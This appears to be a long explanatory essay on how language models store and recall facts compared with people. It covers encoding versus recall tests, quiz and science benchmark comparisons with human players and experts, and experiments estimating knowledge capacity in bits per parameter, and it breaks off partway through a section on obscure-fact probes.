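# Where AI systems store and recall knowledge better than people, and where they fail

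## What do storing, retrieving, reasoning and judging mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and every chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is built on one. These models can answer factual questions from more fields than any one person has studied. But they fail to recall facts that they stored in training, state false facts in the same tone as true ones, and have trouble learning new facts. The leading models of late 2026 also reason very well, so it is hard to tell whether a model recalled a correct answer or worked it out.

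Storing a fact, retrieving it, reasoning from it and judging what to do about it are different abilities, and skill in one does not guarantee skill in another. We need to define these terms before we can say which of these things AI systems do better than every person, and what that implies about their general competence.

### What a language model is

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so a hundred-word answer takes at least a hundred rounds. The output depends on the model's weights, a long list of numbers. Google's Gemma 3, a family of fairly small models, includes versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion weights.

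Training sets the weights, which start out random. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer's software runs the model over an enormous collection of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The weights come to store many facts this way, because facts improve prediction. For example, a page about the early days of the band Oasis is easier to predict if the weights somehow store the name of the club where they first played. In the second stage, post-training, example conversations and graded attempts turn a program that continues documents into one that answers questions and works through problems. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, so a user's corrections in conversation don't change them.

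### Three sources of an answer

If someone asks a model where Oasis played their first gig, it may produce the answer, the Boardwalk club in Manchester, from its weights. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state alone from its weights (also called parameters), with no documents or search. A closed-book question is one the model has to answer from this knowledge.

The answer may instead be in the context window, the text that a model can read at once while answering. This includes the question, the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. If the window contains a biography of the band, the model can copy the name of the club from it and needs its weights only to read the text.

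The answer may also come from an outside search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents that seem relevant and puts them in the context window, and the model answers from those. The fact itself is stored in a database or on a website that somebody else maintains, and the search can miss it.

The user sees the same sentence in all three cases. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, a conceptual paper on testing machines for general intelligence, gives two hypothetical examples of how this can cause confusion. In the first, a model with room for 200,000 tokens of context appears to remember a user's preferences, but it loses them when the context is removed because it never learned anything durable. In the second, a model does well on retrieval tasks with document search switched on but hallucinates at a high rate with it off. Its good score, Reynolds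 writes, "was measuring the database, not the model". The point seems right, and it applies to people as well. A person with a phone can also search outside sources, so a comparison between people and machines means little unless it specifies what each could consult.

### Encoding, recall and recognition

Even in a closed-book test, a model may answer wrongly either because it never stored the fact during training or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test designed to distinguish these causes, and uses the Oasis gig as an example. The test has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

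A model encodes a fact if its weights store it. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most commercial models, and researchers still dispute how well such inspection works where it is possible, so Calderon and colleagues test the model's behaviour instead. They give the model a passage like one its training data would have contained, cut off just before the key name. For Oasis, the passage would describe the band's beginnings and stop just before the name of the club. If the model fills in the Boardwalk, they count the fact as encoded. A second version replaces the passage's last sentence with a direct question, because a model trained for conversation may continue the original sentence in some other sensible way.

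Recall, which is harder, means producing a stored fact in answer to a newly worded question, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?", without the familiar passage leading up to it. WikiProfile has two questions like this in different phrasings, and two more in the opposite direction, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model may get the first kind right and the second wrong, a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

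Recognition means picking the right answer from a list, such as the Boardwalk, the Haçienda, the International and King Tut's Wah Wah Hut. This is easier than recall because the answer is on the list and partial knowledge helps. Someone who knows that King Tut's is in Glasgow, for example, can infer that a new Manchester band probably didn't start there. Even a blind guess is right one time in four.

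The exact definitions matter, because they affect how large the gap between encoding and recall looks. Each model answers every question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. If *c* of them are correct and *i* incorrect, the grade for the question is

g = c / (c + i)

and a grade above 0.5 counts as a pass. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions. It "knows" the fact, which is the paper's word for reliable recall, only if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry on purpose. One success is enough to prove that the fact is in there somewhere, whereas a fact that comes out under one phrasing and not another is of limited use. Still, one pass out of two is a lower bar than four out of four, and some gap would probably appear even if all six questions were equally hard. It is unlikely to explain everything,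 given that the strongest models encoded at least 95 percent of the facts and still failed to recall many of them.

In the encoding test, the model also may not use thinking, which is the text a model generates for itself before its final answer. With thinking allowed, a correct answer might come from somewhere other than storage.

### Reasoning and judgement

Calderon and colleagues show how that could happen. A model might never have stored the club's name in connection with Oasis during training. It could still answer "the Boardwalk" correctly by reasoning that the band formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a famous music club there in the 1990s, and that the club put on early gigs by emerging bands. This reasoning is weak, since other Manchester clubs would fit nearly as well, but a marker who sees only the correct answer cannot distinguish it from recall.

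Reasoning is using given or recalled premises to derive an answer that is not stored. For example, a model might be asked how many months passed between Oasis's first gig and the night Alan McGee, co-owner of the label that signed them, discovered the band. Probably very few documents state the answer, so the model has to recall August 1991 and May 1993 and work out the difference, which is 21 months. If it recalls one date wrongly, correct arithmetic will still give a wrong answer. If the user supplies both dates, the question tests only reasoning.

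Judgement is deciding what matters, what to trust and what to do when no stored answer settles the question. McGee found Oasis at King Tut's, where they were not on the bill and the club at first refused them entry. He and the band have since given contradictory accounts of how they got in. A biographer has to believe one side, print both versions or decide that the matter deserves only a brief mention. Even a model that recalled every published interview on the subject would still have to choose, and it could not deduce the choice from the interviews. Such questions have no answer key, so judgement is much harder to grade than recall.

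Writing the whole biography would take all of these abilities over many months, as well as dealing with many things nobody planned for. It comes closer than any single question to testing general competence. General competence means doing well across varied and unfamiliar tasks, including long ones, without special preparation.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact, such as the claim that Oasis first played at the Haçienda. Abstention is saying "I don't know" instead of answering. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 percent confidence.

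A test can measure recall and largely ignore the other two. WikiProfile's grade counts only correct and incorrect answers, so a model that named the Boardwalk twice and abstained six times would get full marks, as would one that named it eight times. This makes little difference to the results, because answers that were neither right nor wrong made up less than 5 percent of the total. But a high grade is no evidence that a model abstains when it should.

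Fame also matters. Oasis have sold over 100 million records, and plenty of writers have described their first gig. Far fewer have written about Bobby Paterson, the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money and is the answer to another WikiProfile question. Researchers call a fact that appears rarely in the training text a long-tail fact. They can seldom count the appearances, so they use a substitute measure, in this case the number of visits to the Wikipedia page.

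### How psychologists divide the same ground

Psychologists distinguished acquired knowledge from the ability to solve new problems long before language models existed. In 1943 Raymond Cattell proposed that adults have two kinds of mental capacity. Fluid ability is a general power "to discriminate and perceive relations" in both new and familiar material. Crystallised ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which were originally built through fluid ability but no longer need it. In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) examined the letters between Cattell and the psychologist Donald Hebb and concluded that Cattell had adopted Hebb's idea and renamed it.

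Hebb's interest came from patients who had had brain surgery. About eight years after surgery on his right temporal lobe, one man scored well above average on language tests but below average on tests with blocks and mazes. Hebb wrote that the man's conversation might easily have seemed "convincing evidence of unimpaired intelligence if no other tests had been given". This is a single patient, and the difference between language tests and block puzzles doesn't exactly match the difference between knowledge and reasoning. Even so, the case is a useful warning against judging a machine by conversation alone.

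Crystallised ability can grow well into adulthood, while fluid ability levels off in young adulthood and then declines, according to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, a study of adolescents. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review, notes that many tasks, in the laboratory and outside it, need both. It also counts numeracy as crystallised, which complicates the example of the 21 months, because people learn the method at school even though they haven't stored the answer. People need fluid ability in the strict sense when no practised method fits.

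Cattell's pair later became part of a larger map, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme. Psychologists built it by factor analysis: they gave many people many tests, looked for groups of tests on which scores rose and fell together, and treated each group as the sign of one underlying ability. Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, describe three levels, with general intelligence at the top, 17 broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted the scheme to machines, as the basis for a score of how near an AI system comes to a well-educated adult. Four of the abilities bear directly on knowledge and its use, and the human and machine versions differ slightly:

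| Ability | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding and using culturally significant knowledge, concepts and skills | Breadth of factual understanding of the world |
| Memory storage | Storing information in long-term memory | Continually learning new information |
| Memory retrieval | Rapid and accurate access to long-term memory | Fluent and precise access to stored knowledge, without hallucination |
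| Reasoning | Solving novel problems without previously learned information or habits | Solving novel problems without relying only on learned schemas |

The split between storage and retrieval is fairly recent. Older versions of the scheme combined them in one factor, but Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky (2025), in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, write that later evidence pointed to two. Some of that evidence comes from McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, who found signs of separate learning and retrieval aspects of long-term memory in test scores from people aged 9 to 19. Reynolds still treats storage and retrieval as a single factor and separates them only for clarity of analysis. The separation is hard to avoid for language models, because a single factor would leave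 no category for a fact that a model encodes but cannot recall.

Hendrycks and colleagues, however, define "storage" as taking in new information from recent experience, so by their definition a model can have millions of facts encoded from its training and no storage ability. They also class hallucination under retrieval. That fits better when a model has learned a fact but fails to recall it than when it never learned the fact and makes up an answer. None of their ten abilities is judgement in the biographer's sense. The nearest is probably planning, which they count as part of reasoning.

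The scheme does not settle whether general intelligence exists. John Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction, while John Carroll thought it might reflect something biological (McGrew, 2023, *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*). Neither disputed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. This pattern gives some reason to expect good sense from somebody who knows a great deal. But it comes from human test scores, and it may not hold for a program that acquired its knowledge by predicting text.

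## Where do AI systems recall more than people?

To compare the memory of people and AI systems fairly, researchers must ask both the same questions under the same rules and report who the people were. Hardly any comparisons meet all these conditions. The oldest comparisons come from quizzes, which reward speed and lucky guesses as well as knowledge.

In February 2011 IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson had no internet connection, but it searched a large store of documents that IBM had loaded beforehand. Because it relied on this search and was not a modern language model, its win is weak evidence about the knowledge that models store in their parameters. Contestants also race to press a buzzer, so the winner of a clue may just be the quickest of three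 players who all knew the answer. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do great minds think alike?* that the match covered only a few dozen questions.

### Quizbowl players and seventy systems

Gor and colleagues had far more data. They used quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question is a series of clues, typically five sentences long, that starts with the hardest and ends with a giveaway. They took the answers of 155 experienced players from the logs of Protobowl, an online platform, and put the same questions to about 70 systems, including language models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, programs that only search Wikipedia, and combinations of the two. They turned each question into several test items, the first with one clue, the next with two, and so on, for a total of 3,042.

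Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers pooled players of similar skill into groups of 5, 10 and 15 to cover more questions. They compared the systems with these groups and with five single players. Where several members of a group had answered the same question, the majority answer counted as the group's.

A single total would have hidden the differences between kinds of question, so Gor and colleagues adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates people's skills and the questions' difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version the probability of a correct answer is

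p = σ( r₁(s₁ − d₁) + … + r₅(s₅ − d₅) )

Each *s* is the contestant's skill on one of five dimensions, each *d* is the question's difficulty on that dimension, and each *r* is the dimension's relevance to the question. The five relevances add up to 1. The function σ turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5 and 2 into about 0.88, so a contestant whose skills match the difficulty has an even chance. The software found the five dimensions by itself, and the researchers named them after looking at the questions.

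| Dimension | Typical question | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Describes events and characters, often fictional, without naming them | People |
| History and events | Links several clues about people, places and events | The larger language models, often ahead of people |
| Scientific facts | Asks for a concept from a particular science | Both people and large models |
| Cultural records | Asks which author, artist or leader did something well known | Most contestants, since the questions are fairly easy |
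| Complex semantics | Describes a popular event in long, involved sentences | Search programs, which easily found the right document |

One history question asks about a man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a castle, a specific clue that a model can match if it has stored how Richard the Lionheart died. People did better on questions that share little wording with the Wikipedia page about the answer. Gor and colleagues credit human intuition, though that is an interpretation. They also write that GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on complex questions of this type, so the human lead may come partly from pooling players into groups. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and such questions require inference as well as recall. Models now reason much better, so the lead may well have disappeared.

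### Two quizzes outside English

The gap was much larger in a test with Japanese quiz questions. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) used 3,968 questions from a quiz app whose players write the questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 95.0 percent correctly, while the app's players averaged 41.6 percent.

Nobody knows how skilled those players were, and the app let them buzz in before the full question had appeared, which lowers accuracy. The researchers therefore also tested GPT-4o on only the beginning of each question. It scored 92.0 percent with three quarters of the text, 76.0 percent with half, and 44.2 percent with a quarter, which is still slightly above the players' average. This only roughly imitates buzzing, because players choose when to buzz. The marking is also a weak point, because GPT-4o itself judged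 which inexact answers were acceptable spelling variants. However, 83.6 percent of its answers matched the official answer exactly, which is twice the players' score.

GPT-4o still missed some questions that most players found easy. One asked for the portable light used in camping whose name comes from the Ancient Greek for "torch". Two thirds of the players said "lantern", but GPT-4o often said "torch". GPT-4o's score also depended more than the players' did on whether Wikipedia covered the answer. It fell from 96.6 percent when the answer had its own Wikipedia article to 87.3 percent when the answer had no entry, while the players' score fell by little more than one point.

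People did better than AI models on some topics in a French quiz. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, collected 8,640 multiple-choice questions on 288 topics and tested 30 open-weight models, which anyone can download. All were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The models did best on history and geography and worst on music, films, celebrities and news. For example, every model chose the right diameter for a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly answered what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant.

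The researchers then gave five French speakers the questions from the models' six best and six worst topics. On average, the models scored higher than the people on their best topics and lower on their worst. On the worst topics, people's scores fell gradually from the beginner questions to the expert ones. A person who knows little about a singer, for example, usually still knows the biggest hit. The models stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing at every level.

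Mosolova and Seddah call their study a pilot because it included only five people. They also tested none of the leading commercial models. The larger models in their sample mostly did better than the smaller ones but were still weak on popular culture, so it is unclear how a frontier model would do on French celebrities.

### Questions for people with doctorates

GPQA Diamond compares models with specialists on 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports, in the list of tests on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, that experts with doctorates got 65 percent right and skilled non-experts with web access got 34 percent. These scores seem to be for the larger GPQA collection that the 198 questions come from, so they are approximate for Diamond.

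Models have since passed the experts by a wide margin. AI Stats, a website that collects published scores, lists 91.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.8 percent for GPT-5.4, dating from February and March 2026. Many such scores come from the developers, who have an interest in them. But the research organisation Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA figures with its own test runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that most agreed closely. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for ranking models, because leading models now score so near the top that the test hardly separates them.

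The firm calls GPQA Diamond a scientific reasoning test, and most of its questions probably require some reasoning as well as knowledge of facts. The scores are good evidence that models answer specialist questions better than specialists do, but they don't show how much of that lead comes from recall.

### Short factual questions

SimpleQA comes closer to testing recall alone. OpenAI had people write its 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer that does not change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One question asks for the exact day the Recording Industry Association of America certified a Carrie Underwood album as gold. Another asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. GPT-4o got 38.2 percent right, and o1-preview, an early model trained to think before answering, got 42.7 percent.

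The human figure of 94.4 percent measures how well people look up answers, not how well they remember them. It comes from a quality check in which a third question writer, who had not seen the official answers, answered 1,000 of the questions and cited sources. Wei and colleagues examined the 56 answers that the automatic marker had rejected and found that 15 were correct and 28 came from faulty questions, which left only 13 real mistakes. They give no score for people working from memory. It would surely be very low, since hardly anyone outside the family and a few linguists has had reason to learn whom Comrie married.

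*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions because the original SimpleQA contained wrong official answers and had too many questions on some topics. The best Google score on this set rose from 54.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 percent with Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and Google has released several stronger models since. Claude Fable 5.1 leads AA-Omniscience, a newer recall test, with 68 percent correct. Neither test has a human baseline.

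Scores also depend on whether a model will guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of the questions when the prompt did not encourage guessing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and refusals fell below 1 percent on average. This instruction makes comparison with people somewhat fairer, because quiz players also guess when there is no penalty.

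### What the advantage consists of

The clearest advantage of AI systems is breadth. Skilled people who answered GPQA questions outside their own fields did little better than chance. A leading model does as well as or better than the specialists across the whole set, and it can also answer questions about medieval sieges and Japanese camping equipment. No person has been shown to have this breadth, and a lifetime is probably too short to read enough.

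AI systems also recall precise details better than people. About a third of the answers in SimpleQA are dates and another 15 percent are numbers, which people rarely remember exactly unless they have a reason to. The history questions in quizbowl, on which large models often beat people, are full of specific names and places. GPT-4o scored lower on Japanese questions with numerical answers than on the rest, possibly because many of them involve counting, such as how many American states have a coastline. Its score of 92.2 percent was still far above the players' 39.7 percent.

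None of these studies directly compares how many seconds people and models take to answer. The Japanese experiment measures speed by how much of the question is needed, and GPT-4o could match the average player after reading a quarter of it. In everyday use, a model usually begins a short answer within seconds, although reasoning before answering can make it much slower.

AI models can answer questions in more languages than most people can, but their accuracy varies by language. Mosolova and Seddah put 3,300 of their questions to the models in six European languages. Average accuracy was 51 percent in English and French, between 46 and 47 percent in Italian, German and Spanish, and 45 percent in Dutch. The best model, Aya Expanse 32B, scored 69 percent in French and 61 percent in Dutch on the same facts. A person fluent in both languages would not normally forget a film's director when the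 question changes from French to Dutch.

AI systems are also more available than human specialists. A developer can run copies of the same model on thousands of machines to answer users everywhere at any hour, while a specialist can talk to only a few people at a time. But the copies share the same gaps and errors. If a model has stored the wrong date for a battle, every user is likely to get that wrong date, whereas a hundred historians would not all make the same mistake.

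### How well the comparisons hold up

A team in which each member answers the questions nearest to their own work is harder to beat at trivia than one person. The pooled quizbowl groups are a poor substitute for such a team, because their members had similar skill levels and a majority vote can overrule the one player who knows the answer. GPQA is better evidence because, if its experts answered questions in their own fields, their score of 65 percent is roughly what a panel of specialists would get without conferring. So the claim that AI systems have an advantage in documented science holds even against specialists, at least for the mixture of recall and reasoning that GPQA requires.

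AI systems' advantage in recall is much less secure for knowledge that nobody has written down. A curator who has looked after one museum's collection for thirty years knows things about it that appear in no text, so a model cannot have learned them from its training data. The tests exclude this knowledge by design. SimpleQA's question writers had to link to a web page supporting each answer, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google that includes a closed-book part, accepts only answers found in Wikipedia. Without these rules nobody could mark the answers, but they limit the tests to facts a model has probably had a chance to read.

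Giving people a search engine changes the result on some tests but hardly matters on others. On SimpleQA, a careful person with the web gets nearly everything right, well above the best closed-book score that Google reported in 2025. On GPQA, non-experts with the web got only 34 percent. This is probably because a web page states the date of a gold certification outright, whereas answering a hard chemistry question requires knowing what to search for and understanding the results. For simple facts, models are better than people only when both work from memory. When people can search, models are only faster and more convenient.

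The way researchers choose questions can also distort the scores. SimpleQA's question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. For example, a model might answer half of all questions correctly 95 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time, for an overall accuracy of 57.5 percent. If the questions are filtered using four independent attempts by that model, a question it gets right with probability *q* is kept with probability 1 − *q*⁴, which is about 0.19 for the easy half and nearly 1 for the hard half. The model would score only about 32 percent on the remaining questions.

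A model can therefore know a great deal and still score low on SimpleQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used to select the questions, scored even lower than GPT-4o, so the questions seem to be hard for models in general. SimpleQA Verified and the closed-book part of the FACTS tests were also filtered to favour questions that models find hard. This selection lowers models' scores, so it cannot explain their advantage over people.

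The French study has a related problem, because Mosolova and Seddah chose the twelve topics by the models' scores. This made some reversal between the best and worst topics almost certain, so the result cannot show whether people or models would do better across all 288 topics. The selection does not so easily explain why the beginner questions were easier for people but not for the models.

Leaked questions could make models look better than they are. The quizbowl questions had been public since 2011, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what was in the models' training data. For this reason, Gor and colleagues warn against calling near-perfect scores superhuman. Epoch AI suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on questions from SimpleQA Verified. Leakage undermines claims about recall less than claims about reasoning, because a model that remembers a published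 answer has still recalled something, and quizbowl players study old questions too. But the score then overstates how well the model knows facts that no quiz has asked about. Some evidence suggests that leakage is not the main source of the models' high scores. Artificial Analysis keeps part of AA-Omniscience private, and across 86 models the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points.

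Lucky guesses raise everyone's score on multiple-choice tests, but they raise weak contestants' scores most. If contestants guess blindly among GPQA's four options whenever they don't know the answer, the share they actually know is (score − 0.25) / 0.75, which is 53 percent for the experts, 12 percent for the non-experts and 90 percent for GPT-5.4. These figures are rough because real guesses are seldom blind, but removing the guesses widens the models' lead. The model was also far ahead on the Japanese quiz, which required free answers. The French scores are harder to interpret because the software calculated which of the four options was most probable under each model, instead of having the model write an answer.

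These tests all ask for one fact at a time, but people more often want a longer explanation. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared short and long answers from 16 models on 600 queries. It found that a model can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, then get it wrong in an account of his life. One wrong answer also made the next more likely. People might make the same kind of error, but none of the comparisons with models tested people on long answers. The models' lead over people is therefore well supported for isolated questions but largely unmeasured for longer texts.

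## How much can a model store?

A model has a fixed number of weights, or parameters, so it can store only a limited amount of information. Researchers measure this limit in bits per parameter by estimating how much information a model has learned and dividing that by its number of parameters.

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of *n* equally likely values takes log₂ *n* bits, so a birth month takes about 3.6 bits and a university from a list of 300 takes about 8.2. The length of the university's name doesn't matter, because bits measure only the choice from the list.

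Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on made-up data, because nobody knows how many separate facts ordinary text contains.

### Invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a program to invent millions of people. It gave each one a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. It also gave each a city of work, but this followed from the employer and so added no information. With 2 pronouns, 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers to choose from, the facts about one person come to

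log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

The program turned these facts into short English biographies, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on nothing else. They then checked how much probability each model gave to the correct names and facts, ignoring the filler words around them. A model that is certain of the right employer gets full credit for it, one that only guesses from the list gets none, and partial knowledge earns something in between. With the model's remaining uncertainty in bits, the formula is

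R = N × [ (log₂ N₀ − a) + (log₂ S₀ − b) ] / P

Here *N* is the number of people, *N₀* is the number of possible names (160 million), *S₀* is the number of possible combinations of facts, and *P* is the number of weights. The model's average remaining uncertainty is *a* for a name and *b* for a person's facts.

Even a perfect model cannot predict which of the *N* people the next biography will describe, so *a* never falls below log₂ *N*. For 10 million people, that leaves 4 bits per name. Each person then adds 51.6 bits, for a total of about 516 million. Models learned nearly everything as long as the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 290 million parameters should be enough for all 10 million people.

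The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, whether deep or shallow. But these models saw each fact 1,000 times in training. Models that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Junk text lowered capacity much further. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web page carries the name of its site, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The models learned which source was worth remembering without any instruction to favor it.

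At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. The parameters themselves take up 14 gigabytes if each is a 16-bit number. Allen-Zhu and Li believe 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate contain at most 20.5 billion words. That is true only if the text averages less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they assume and do not measure. They also assume that the model saw every fact often enough to store it, and a model of this size is much larger than any they trained.

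### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens instead of facts or sentences. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carries 11 bits and the whole string carries 704. Nothing in a random string helps to predict the rest of it, so a model can beat chance only by memorising.

They measured memorisation as compression:

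bits memorised = bits needed to write down the data − bits needed with the model's help

A compression program that uses the model's predictions needs very few bits for a token the model expects. Morris and colleagues gave each model more and more strings until the number of bits memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained with 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and those trained with 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83, so doubling the size of every weight raised capacity by only 9 percent.

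With ordinary text, a model can also predict well because it has learned something general. For example, a model that correctly gives 2 to the power of 100 may have calculated it. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text, and counted as memorised only what the smaller model predicted better. As the training set grew, the models memorised individual passages until they were full. After that, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest this may be because a full model has to save space by sharing information between examples.

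Commercial models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it cannot have kept more than a tiny part of its training text word for word.

### Why the figures differ

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted this method and got only 0.785 bits per parameter. They needed a capacity figure for the models in their study of grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. Each model had to learn random labels for random groups of four tokens, and each label held about 6.8 bits.

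These models had only about 5,500 to 20,700 weights. Song and Ye also trained them with two methods that tend to discourage memorisation: dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. They say their figure is what these models stored, not an upper limit, so it doesn't contradict the higher figures. Their main experiments complicate the idea that models generalise because they have run out of room to memorise. Some small models learned the general rule for a kind of division straight away, although their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorise the examples.

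Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could learn a whole set of invented facts without error. Each fact had the form "Paris, capital of, France". They showed the model every fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings with unusual care. For all but the smallest sets, the result was again about 2 bits.

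| Study | What the models learned | Largest model, in weights | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | About 500 million | 2 to 2.3 at best |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 20 million | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | About 20,700 | 0.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Invented three-part facts | About 320,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |

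Number formats explain little of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li could round their trained weights to 8 bits with almost no loss, although rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7. The training material probably matters more. A model trained on biographies has to use some of its weights for English sentences, and the capacity score doesn't count those. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a small effect of this kind when they gave each person a single fixed biography, because the models wasted capacity on memorising its wording. None of the four papers explains the whole range from 0.8 to 3.6. For factual knowledge, 2 bits is the most relevant figure, since two quite different experiments with facts produced it.

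Basareh and colleagues dispute the common assumption that a model's processing layers must grow in proportion to the number of facts. In their largest experiment, the layers needed only 4,617 weights to handle 49,920 facts. That count excludes the model's embedding table, which contains a row of weights for every token the model can read.

This result fits the 2-bit limit, because the whole model still stored about 2 bits per parameter. Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or some 150 for each weight in the layers, which is more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which made up 99 percent of the model. The table was so large because each person or place had its own token. Commercial models have a fixed set of tokens and build most names from several of them, so it is unclear whether their layers could stay so small.

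The same experiments showed that related facts take up less space. If one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true, and a model can use that rule instead of storing both facts. Models trained on such pairs could be smaller than models trained on the same number of unrelated facts.

### Human memory in bits

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the functional capacity of human memory at around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He based this on what people learn and retain. For one estimate, he used a dictionary study of how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits per word. On these figures, the model with 7 billion weights could store about 14 times as much as a person.

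Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* puts the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At a few bits each, they could hold tens of thousands to millions of times more than Landauer's figure. But the brain is highly redundant, and nobody knows how many of its synapses contribute to memory. Landauer's figure also measures how much people remember rather than their underlying capacity, as he made clear in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Models have a similar gap, since 7 billion 16-bit weights take up 112 billion bits but can store about 14 billion bits of facts.

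Even the two functional estimates are hard to compare, because the one for models covers only facts that would fit in a table. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a model with 500 million weights, which is very small by current standards, could store as much as a person remembers.

Psychologists call such general knowledge semantic memory. People also have episodic memory, which Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* defines as the ability to remember the episodes of our lives, such as what we did two days ago. They remember faces, voices and smells, and they retain skills. The psychologist Denis Cousineau, for example, practised finding unfamiliar shapes in a display for about 70 sessions. When he trained again 22 years later, he still had much of the speed he had gained. There is no agreed way to measure these kinds of memory in bits.

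People and models also learn under different conditions. A person can remember a striking piece of news after hearing it once, whereas the models needed 1,000 exposures to reach 2 bits per parameter. The comparison suggests that a model has room for more facts than any person learns, but it doesn't measure which memory is larger overall.

### Obscure facts and the size of a model

If facts take up space in a model, the number of obscure facts it knows should show roughly how large it is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this idea to estimate the size of commercial models, whose developers usually keep the number of weights secret. Its author, Bojie Li, is chief scientist at Pine AI, which makes AI assistants.

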